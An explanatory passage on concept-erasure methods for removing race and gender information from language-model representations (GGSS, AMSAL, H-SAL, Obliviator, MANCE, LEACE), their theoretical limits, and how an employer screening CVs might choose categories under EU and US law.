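Karvonen and Marks suggest replacing single directions with subspaces to cover more groups. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *GGSS* for models that answer questions about images. They use 480 photographs that show the same person as a member of five races and two genders. Five races give four directions, in line with the k − 1 rule. The edit rotates the activations away from these directions without changing the activations' length. It rotates them most where the racial signal is strongest, which spares parts of the image such as the background.

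| Study | Races | Genders |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Black, white | Female, male |
| Nguyen and Tan | Asian, Black, Latino, white | Not edited |
| Shan and Mueller | Asian, Black, Hispanic, white | Female, male |
| Lin and colleagues | None (nationality instead) | Female, male |
| *GGSS* | Five perceived races | Female, male |

Across four models, *GGSS* reduced the average of several bias scores by 55 to 90 percent. LEACE, applied at the same layer, did better on one model but worse on average, with a mean reduction of 49 percent compared with 71 percent. The researchers chose the strength of each edit using the same tests they report, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. The race scores summarise differences over all five groups, so they don't show whether every group benefited.

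At full strength, the edit left the models hardly able to name a person's race, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to removing the attribute. At half strength, one model's ability to recognise race stayed within 4 percentage points of its original level, and the edit still achieved 55 percent of the full-strength reduction on one of the race tests. The edit treats race and gender separately, and the researchers leave intersectional groups to future work.

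Audits can use the same categories. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) reset activations to a neutral point, much as the midpoint edit does, then push them towards either end of a feminine–masculine or a Black–white direction and record how the model's decision changes. This often revealed a dependence on gender or race that changing words in the prompt had missed, but it cannot show how the model treats a group that neither direction represents.

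## Would an eraser without labels, or a nonlinear one, avoid the choice?

Neither would avoid the choice. An eraser that doesn't need a label for each person still needs a list of possible labels, or a set of texts that somebody picked. An eraser that blocks nonlinear probes removes the categories in its labels more thoroughly than LEACE does, but it leaves other distinctions in place.

### Guessing who has which label

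A developer may know roughly how many women and men are in a dataset without knowing who they are. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, developed a method called AMSAL for this situation. It takes the representations, the list of possible labels and the approximate share of each label. It first assigns labels at random, then repeats two steps:

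1. Treat the current labels as correct and find the directions in which the representations covary most with them.
2. Give each text the label that fits it best along those directions, while keeping the number of texts per label within 20 to 30 percent of the expected number.

After at most 100 rounds, it deletes the directions it has found.

AMSAL sometimes guesses the labels very accurately. It recovered every label for the 15,000 male- and female-biased word vectors often used to test erasers, but so did an ordinary clustering algorithm. On BERT vectors of the biographies in Bias in Bios, AMSAL got 85 percent of the genders right, but on vectors from FastText, an older model, it got only about 55 percent right, little better than chance.

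The method failed on DIAL, where the tweets were split evenly between the two dialects and between happy and sad. The guessed labels matched the dialect in 55 to 59 percent of cases and the sentiment in 74 to 76 percent, so the algorithm had mostly found sentiment. After the edit, a classifier's accuracy on sentiment fell from 77 to 52 percent, and the gap between the dialects grew from 0.14 to 0.17.

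AMSAL uses no information about a label except its share of the data, so it can't distinguish dialect from sentiment when each has two equally common values. It looks for the split that covaries most with the vectors. If the dialects lie at 1 and −1 on one axis and the sentiments at 2 and −2 on another, it will choose sentiment. Shao and colleagues write that the problem shrinks when the shares differ, and they tested this with 80 percent of tweets in one sentiment class. But the score for recognising sentiment still fell from 0.66 to 0.49, close to the 0.444 that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

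AMSAL also gives every text exactly one label from the list. With the list "male, female", it would assign nonbinary people to one of the two, and nobody could look up which.

### Self-descriptions instead of labels

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces labels with texts that people wrote about themselves. Its method, H-SAL, turns each self-description into a vector h, calculates the covariance between h and the representation x being edited, and deletes the k directions of x that covary most with h. Nobody has to name an attribute, and one edit can reduce several kinds of bias.

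They tested H-SAL on answers from four Stack Exchange websites, where users vote on each other's answers. A classifier predicted from the question's title and the answer whether the answer would score above a threshold. The self-descriptions came from the users' profiles. The table shows how much accuracy varied between groups, in percentage points, averaged over three language models. "Labels" is SAL, a linear eraser fitted on the attribute itself.

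| Website | Country, no edit | Country, labels | Country, profiles | Gender, no edit | Gender, labels | Gender, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| SuperUser | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

For country, profiles worked better than labels on three of the four websites. For gender, none of the changes is larger than the 1.5 to 4.6 points of uncertainty from the size of the test set.

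H-SAL's advantage for country comes partly from a larger edit. It deleted 50 directions, while an edit based on labels for five countries can delete only a few. When H-SAL deleted five, the gap was about the same as with labels on Stack Overflow, at 3.2 points, and worse on Mathematics, at 8.4. The larger edit also lowered the classifier's accuracy on Mathematics from 61.0 to 57.1 percent, where guessing would give 50, while the edit based on labels left it at 60.9.

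A profile can stand in for an attribute only if it is closely related to it. Suppose the direction that H-SAL deletes has a correlation of a with some feature of the profile, and that feature has a correlation of b with gender. If no correlation among the three is negative, Shao and colleagues show that the deleted direction must have a correlation with gender of at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

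This is above zero only if a² + b² is greater than 1. In the experiment, a probe predicted gender from the profiles with 62 to 75 percent accuracy. For two groups of equal size, 75 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so a would have to exceed 0.87 for the formula to guarantee anything. The edit may still remove gender in practice, but a developer can't count on it.

H-SAL requires a choice of texts instead of a choice of categories. Profiles on a programming site mention employers, degrees and native languages, so H-SAL removes that information. It may also remove signs of expertise, which would explain some of the lost accuracy. On a dating site, it would remove different information. H-SAL can learn little about race from profiles that rarely mention it.

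Small groups are at a disadvantage here too. For a trait that a share p of people mention, the covariance between the trait and the representation is

p(1 − p) × (average with the trait − average without it).

If the two averages are equally far apart in both cases, a trait that half of all users mention has a covariance about 25 times as large as one that 1 percent mention. H-SAL deletes the directions with the largest covariance first, so it may never reach the rarer trait. Deleting every direction with any covariance would not solve this, because a profile's vector can have as many dimensions as an answer's, and the edit could then delete everything.

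The researchers also needed categories to test the result. They inferred gender by comparing usernames with lists of boys' and girls' names from England and Wales, and kept only the five most common countries on each site. They did not test race. Between 8 and 11 percent of users had no usable profile text, so the researchers left them out of the benchmark.

### Erasers that block nonlinear probes

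Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, removes differences that LEACE cannot detect, such as the one in the earlier example, where men are at 1 or −1 on some axis, women are at 0, and only the square of the coordinate covaries with gender. Obliviator measures the covariance between the label and a large family of smooth functions of the representation, and trains a neural network to reduce it to zero. If the covariance reaches zero for every function in a rich enough family, the representation is independent of the label. After each round of training, a second step strengthens information that is worth keeping and does not covary with the label.

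On the biographies and on two versions of DIAL, this method lowered the accuracy of nonlinear probes for gender and dialect to about chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. When 80 percent of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80 percent of the sad ones were in Standard American English, erasing dialect damaged information about sentiment more than it did in balanced data.

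MANCE, from Avitan and colleagues, is designed to do less damage by keeping each edited vector close to vectors that real texts produce. It trains a neural probe to predict the attribute and calculates which change to a vector would most affect the probe's prediction. It then keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar, unedited vectors vary. Each step moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. The method repeats this for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds.

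The strongest version first applies LEACE and deletes two directions in which the categories differ most in their spread. After these two linear edits alone, a neural probe's accuracy for gender was still an average of 14.8 points above the majority guess across 13 language models. The full method reduced this to 1.0 point. When the loss of accuracy for profession was limited to 5 points, the full method brought accuracy for gender to within half a point of chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. Akbari and colleagues set no such limit, so this does not contradict their results.

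Both experiments on gender used male and female labels. MANCE as published takes a label with two values, although a separate probe for each category would extend it to more. It has not been tested on race, and it needs enough similar examples around each vector, which a small group may not have. Someone also has to list what to preserve. Avitan and colleagues measured damage only to attributes they had named in advance, such as profession, and they note that this does not cover everything a representation contains.

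A stronger eraser does not help a group that the labels leave out. In the earlier example, half of the people labelled "Asian" average (0, 2), the other half average (0, −2), and everyone else averages (0, 0). LEACE changes nothing here. A nonlinear probe could still recognise many Asian people by their distance from the centre, so a perfect eraser would have to change the data. It could move a random half of everyone else up by 2 and the other half down by 2. If all the groups are scattered around their averages in the same way, no probe can then distinguish Asian people from others. But the averages of the two Asian groups are still four units apart.

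### What a perfect eraser can keep

This is also how the best possible eraser behaves in theory. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can survive when nothing about the attribute does. Let X be the original representation, A the category and Z the edited representation. The eraser sees only X, so Z contains nothing about A that X does not. If Z also reveals nothing about A, then

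I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

The left side is the information Z gives about X. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows the category. An eraser can therefore keep at most the information that distinguishes members of the same category.

The paper gives an example with four equally common representations, two in each category. The eraser sends the first member of each category to one point and the second member of each to another. Nobody can infer the category from the resulting point, but anyone who also knows the category can recover the original representation exactly. Any eraser that reaches the limit allows this recovery, so it keeps every difference within a category, including differences between groups that the scheme does not name.

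Reaching the limit requires categories with matching distributions, such as two that each have one common and one rare representation. Otherwise, erasure loses some additional information. The paper's method also has to estimate those distributions, which is hard with few examples. Its experiments on real data erased gender and religion, but not race.

### Ever finer categories

A perfect eraser protects only the categories in the scheme, so the natural response is to split them further. By the coarse/fine rule, splitting never weakens the protection, but it lowers the limit on how much information can survive. Suppose 1,024 people all have different representations and are equally likely to appear. Identifying one of them takes ten yes-or-no answers, or 10 bits. The table shows how many bits a perfect eraser can keep.

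| Categories of equal size | People in each | Bits that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 9 |
| 8 | 128 | 7 |
| 128 | 8 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, hiding the category means hiding who the person is. The eraser has to give everyone the same vector or a random one, so a system for ranking job applicants would have no information to rank them by.

Useful information can disappear well before that point. If the categories are so fine that everyone in each one has the same profession, perfect erasure removes the profession too. The seven main US race categories are far coarser than this, so the argument is not a reason to avoid splitting "Asian" into Chinese, Indian and Hmong. But it means no eraser can protect every possible group and still be useful.

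LEACE reaches the same result more directly. By the k − 1 rule, erasing 769 categories can remove all 768 dimensions of a BERT vector, even if the categories are meaningless. If someone randomly divided a large dataset into 769 groups, the groups' average vectors would differ slightly by chance, and making them all equal would generally require giving everyone the same vector.

### Continuous and overlapping labels

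A compromise is to use overlapping labels, like the self-described gender terms discussed earlier. With 20 such terms, LEACE removes at most 20 directions, whereas a separate category for each combination would require more than a million categories. Overlapping labels also make better use of small samples, because a person with three terms contributes to the estimates for all three. However, interactions between the terms can remain.

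Labels can also be numbers, as in KRaM and H-SAL, and LEACE's condition of zero covariance applies to them too. A label for race could be the share of a person's ancestors from each region. This avoids sharp boundaries, but somebody still has to decide what the numbers measure.

The earlier gender example shows how much that decision matters. Men average (1, 0), women (−1, 0) and nonbinary people (0, −2). Suppose a developer replaces the labels "male" and "female" with a scale from −1 for women to 1 for men and puts nonbinary people at 0. If there are as many women as men, only the first coordinate covaries with the scale. LEACE deletes that coordinate and leaves the nonbinary average 2 units from the averages for men and women, as it does with the two labels.

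Separate scales for femininity and masculinity can solve this problem. If nonbinary people score 0 on both, LEACE removes both coordinates and all three averages become equal. If they score 0.5 on both, the two scores add up to 1 for everyone, so the second scale adds no information and the gap of 2 remains. Many nonbinary people would not choose either pair of scores, and agender and bigender people might give quite different answers.

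## How should the categories to erase be chosen?

The choice of categories depends on what the erasure is for, how many sensitive labels the developer can collect, and what the law lets the developer do with them. A developer may want to comply with discrimination law, remedy a measured harm, or respect how people describe themselves. Some would not erase race or gender at all. One way to compare the options is to imagine an employer that wants to edit a model that screens CVs.

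### One employer, three schemes

The employer has 20,000 past applications, and the model turns each CV into a vector of 768 numbers. Suppose every applicant gave one gender and one race on a form that follows the 2024 US list. By gender, 50 percent are men, 49 percent are women and 1 percent are nonbinary. By race, 54 percent are White, 18 percent Hispanic, 13 percent Black, 12 percent Asian, 1.5 percent Middle Eastern or North African, 1 percent Native American and 0.5 percent Pacific Islander. Race and gender are unrelated among these applicants.

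The employer could defend any of the schemes below. The guarantees come from LEACE and are exact only for the applicants used to fit it.

| Scheme | Directions removed, at most | Groups with equal averages | Who falls outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two genders and two races | 2 | Women and men; Black and White people | Nonbinary people and five of the seven races |
| Three genders and seven races, as separate labels | 8 | Every gender; every race | Combinations such as Black women; groups within a box, such as Hmong or agender people |
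| All 21 combinations | 20 | Every combination, and so every gender and race | Groups within a box |

With two genders and two races, the employer can fit the eraser on only 13,266 people. The other 6,734, about a third of all applicants, lack at least one of the labels. The guarantee for gender also covers only Black and White applicants, so Asian women and Asian men may still have different averages.

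None of the schemes covers disability or age. Wang and colleagues found that language models chose disabled candidates less often, which suggests that adding these categories could matter more than adding a seventh race category.

### Follow the classes in discrimination law

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues for applying this law to AI in hiring. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it. Under the Act, the test for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows sees few other ways to hold employers to account until Congress passes new laws.

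Burrows's argument also applies to erasure, though Burrows does not discuss it. An employer that takes its categories from the law cannot pick whichever groups are convenient, and applicants can go to court if the protection fails.

However, the law lists attributes but not their values, so the employer still has to decide whether "race" means two groups or seven. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion on hiring rules from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes "Asian" and "Hispanic" as overbroad and arbitrary, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions.

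Part of the reply is that the protected attributes overlap, so national origin covers differences between Chinese and Filipino applicants that a single "Asian" box misses. Rough categories are also less of a problem for a ban than for a quota. The same opinion accepts that Congress can prohibit employers from considering these traits, but objects to requiring employers to consider them. An eraser is meant to stop a model from using these traits, although whoever builds it has to use the categories.

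### Follow the harm that someone has measured

Karvonen and Marks took this approach when they edited hiring models. It uses scarce data where it helps most and removes as little as possible from the vectors. If the employer's tests show that the model rejects too many Black women but treats Asian and White applicants alike, a label for Black women is more useful than another race category.

However, a test can miss harm. An employer that had run only Karvonen and Marks's simplest prompts would have found almost no bias and erased nothing. With realistic prompts, the bias varied unpredictably across combinations of details. Karvonen and Marks also worry about biases that get less scrutiny than racial and gender biases.

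Defenders of this approach can answer that the employer should test with its own job descriptions, include many more groups than it plans to erase, and repeat the tests when the prompts change. Testing that many groups is feasible because finding a gap in interview rates takes fewer people than estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. The tests would still miss gaps for groups that nobody thought to include.

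### Follow how people describe themselves

In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev and colleagues point out that software offering only "male" and "female" forces nonbinary users to misgender themselves. They also criticise Genderify, a service that claimed to identify people's gender from a name, email address or username. Such a service would give the employer a gender label for every applicant, but the label could never be "nonbinary".

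Fixed lists also work poorly across cultures. Dev and colleagues mention the muxes of Oaxaca in Mexico and the Jogappas of Karnataka in India, whose identities do not fit an English-language scheme. A company that recruits in several countries would do better to let people write their own answer.

But discrimination often depends on what others perceive, as in the earlier example of Arabic names. Honest answers can also be risky, since some nonbinary people are not out at work. Respondents to Dev and colleagues' survey feared that systems linking information across contexts would expose them.

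The employer can reduce these problems by making the question voluntary, storing the answers apart from the applications and allowing several answers per person. It can also add labels based on names to capture how a reader of the CV would categorise each applicant. Applicants' own answers then determine which categories they belong to, while the name-based labels cover how the model might represent them. This gives the employer more labels to collect and protect.

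### Leave race and gender in the model

Erasure can remove facts that a decision needs. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman, but in a man it counts as anaemia under the World Health Organization's thresholds. A diagnostic model with no information about the patient's sex has to treat both results alike. A single gender label may not be enough, since respondents told Dev and colleagues that healthcare has to consider a person's gender history as well as their identity.

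Similarly, a hiring model may have learned that a year away from work matters less on a woman's CV, because it often reflects parental leave. Erasing gender might make the model penalise all such gaps equally.

The other argument, in line with Benthall and Haynes's critique, is that hiding race hides unequal treatment.

That does not follow for concept erasure, because the edit changes the model's vectors, not the applicants' forms. An auditor can still match each decision with the applicant's race. Opponents can reply that this works only while someone keeps records of race, and US policy is moving away from keeping them. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a 1966 rule that made large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The agency had used these reports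 to look for signs of discrimination.

The case for keeping the attribute is strong in medicine but much weaker in CV screening, where an employer seldom needs to know someone's race or gender to judge whether they can do the job. If career breaks are the problem, the employer can stop the model from lowering anyone's score because of them.

### How many labels the employer needs

Suppose a group's true average lies δ whitened units from everyone else's. With n members and d numbers per vector, the earlier formula for small groups implies that erasure leaves this fraction of the gap for new applicants:

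√(r / (1 + r)), where r = d / (nδ²).

To halve the gap, r must be 1/3, so the employer needs

n = 3d / δ²

people in the group. With d = 768 and a gap of 1, that is 2,304 people. The table shows what this means for the smallest group in each scheme, assuming that the other groups are large.

| Scheme | Smallest group | Members among 20,000 applicants | Applicants needed to halve its gap |
|---|---|---|---|
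| Two genders and two races | Black people | 2,574 | 18,000 |
| Three genders and seven races, separately | Pacific Islanders | 100 | 461,000 |
| All 21 combinations | Nonbinary Pacific Islanders | 1 | 46 million |

The employer has enough data only for two genders and two races. A wider gap takes fewer applicants to close, since doubling δ cuts the required number by three-quarters. Even with δ doubled, the employer would need about 115,000 applicants to halve the gap for Pacific Islanders.

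These figures hold only if everybody fills in the form. If 30 percent leave it blank, the employer needs 43 percent more applicants. The eraser may also fit badly if the people who leave it blank differ from those who fill it in. Generated CVs could ease the shortage, within the limits described earlier.

### What EU law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of them, so the ordinary rules for personal data apply to it. The employer therefore needs a special legal basis for its race labels but not for its gender labels.

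The EU's AI Act provides one for work on bias. The Act originally gave it only to providers of high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the employer buys its CV screener, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer, but an employer that builds its own is both.

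The new rule, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*, permits the use of special categories only "exceptionally" and where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The company must also meet six conditions:

1. It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
2. It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
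3. It controls and documents who has access.
4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Fitting an eraser looks like bias correction in this sense, though the article does not mention the technique. The first condition favours generated CVs. Since Karvonen and Marks found usable race directions using only generated texts, the employer would have to explain why it needs its applicants' real answers. One good reason is that real CVs from different groups differ in more than names and pronouns.

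The ban on sharing makes it hard for a vendor to pool race data from several small employers. LEACE needs only averages and covariances, so each employer could calculate these and send them to the vendor. For a group with one member, however, the average is that person's vector. It is unclear whether data protection authorities would accept the arrangement even for larger groups.

LEACE still works after the employer deletes the labels, because the finished eraser does not need them. But the employer would have to collect new labels to test the eraser again a year later.

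Strict necessity also counts against very fine schemes, because it would be hard to justify collecting data for all 21 combinations when several have too few members to benefit. In their joint opinion on the draft, reported by the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the exception to have a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for such data.

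Article 4a permits deployers to check for bias but does not require them to. Another article does require this of providers of high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment delayed many high-risk obligations, with those for CV screeners delayed until December 2027. Vendors can already use the exception to prepare.

### How US law treats the edit

US law restricts the adjustment more than the data used to make it. Title VII forbids disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of race or another protected trait. It also forbids some practices with a disparate impact, which put one group at a disadvantage even if the employer did not intend it. An employer that edits its model to avoid a disparate impact claim could face a disparate treatment claim.

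In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that an employer may take such a race-conscious step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses Barocas and Selbst's argument that, under *Ricci*, employers may look for discriminatory effects while designing a test but need this strong evidence once they are using a model to make hiring decisions. On that reading, the employer should fit and test its eraser before the model ranks any real candidate. Replacing the model later because too few Black applicants got interviews would be much riskier.

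The form of the edit may also matter legally. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. An edit that adds a fixed amount to the vectors of Black applicants and subtracts it from those of White applicants resembles such an adjustment, since two identical CVs could get different scores. LEACE applies the same formula to everyone without using the applicant's race, so identical vectors stay identical. That makes it easier to defend, but no court seems to have ruled on concept erasure.

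A stricter view of the law could also count against LEACE. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if it is meant to change the racial balance. It also wants courts to presume that selection procedures are related to the job. An employer that takes this view seriously would record that it fitted the eraser to stop the model from using race, and would not set a target for each group's interview rate.

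Such opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind the courts. Former leaders of the agencies concerned have rejected this one. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they object that it relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined and ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of Title VII.

Federal guidance is changing quickly. In June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, though the Supreme Court rulings that allow some such plans still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). The agency also plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests and has sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The official agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027 (National Law Review),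 but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026).

An employer could also face legal risk for not using an eraser. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the applicant shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group. Then the employer shows that the practice serves a business goal. Finally, the applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same goal. If an eraser narrows the gap in interview rates without making the model worse at finding good candidates, a rejected applicant could present the edited model as that alternative.

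States may impose their own duties, but these face legal challenges. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The department claims that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

### Who decides, and what to report

The employer should make the final choice of categories, even if a vendor fits the eraser, because it knows the jobs, sees the applicants and has to answer for the decisions. But it has an interest in choosing a short list that is easy to satisfy, so it should consult workers and applicants from the groups concerned and publish its reasons.

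In this case, separate labels for gender (three categories) and race (seven) are a reasonable starting point. If tests show harm to Black women in particular, the employer can add a label for them. This erases at most one more direction, and the data include 1,274 Black women from which to estimate it. The employer can also keep the labels for small groups, since erasing a poorly estimated direction removes little other information, but it should not claim that those groups are protected.

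The employer must also keep some applicants' data out of the fitting, for the probe tests described earlier and for comparing interview rates. Suppose it sets aside half of the applications, and the model recommends about 20 percent of applicants for an interview. The table gives the 95 percent margin of error for each group's interview rate.

| Group | Applicants in the test half | Margin of error, in percentage points |
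|---|---|---|
| Black people | 1,300 | ±2.2 |
| Black women | 637 | ±3.1 |
| Nonbinary people | 100 | ±7.8 |
| Pacific Islanders | 50 | ±11.1 |
| Nonbinary Pacific Islanders | 0 or 1 | No useful estimate |

The ratio of 0.8 in the US guideline mentioned earlier corresponds here to an interview rate of 16 percent against 20. Detecting that 4-point difference takes about 400 people in the smaller group, fewer than the 2,304 needed to halve a gap in the vectors. The employer could therefore check nonbinary applicants' interview rates after a few years of hiring, long before it could fit a good eraser for them.

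*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), an audit of a hiring algorithm that many employers use, recommends analysing each position separately because pooling them can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. If the model recommends 10 percent of Black and 20 percent of White applicants for one job, and the reverse for another, both groups average 15 percent when each group's applicants are split evenly between the jobs. But separate analysis also shrinks the samples. With 40 positions, the employer's test data would include about 33 Black applicants per position, and the margin of error would grow to 14 percentage points. The employer should publish both the pooled and the separate results.

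Alongside these figures, it should state who assigned the labels, how many people declined to answer, when it fitted the eraser, and how much worse the edited model became at finding suitable candidates. It should also list the groups it could not test. An applicant who is disabled, agender or Hmong could then see that a good result for "gender and race" does not cover them.
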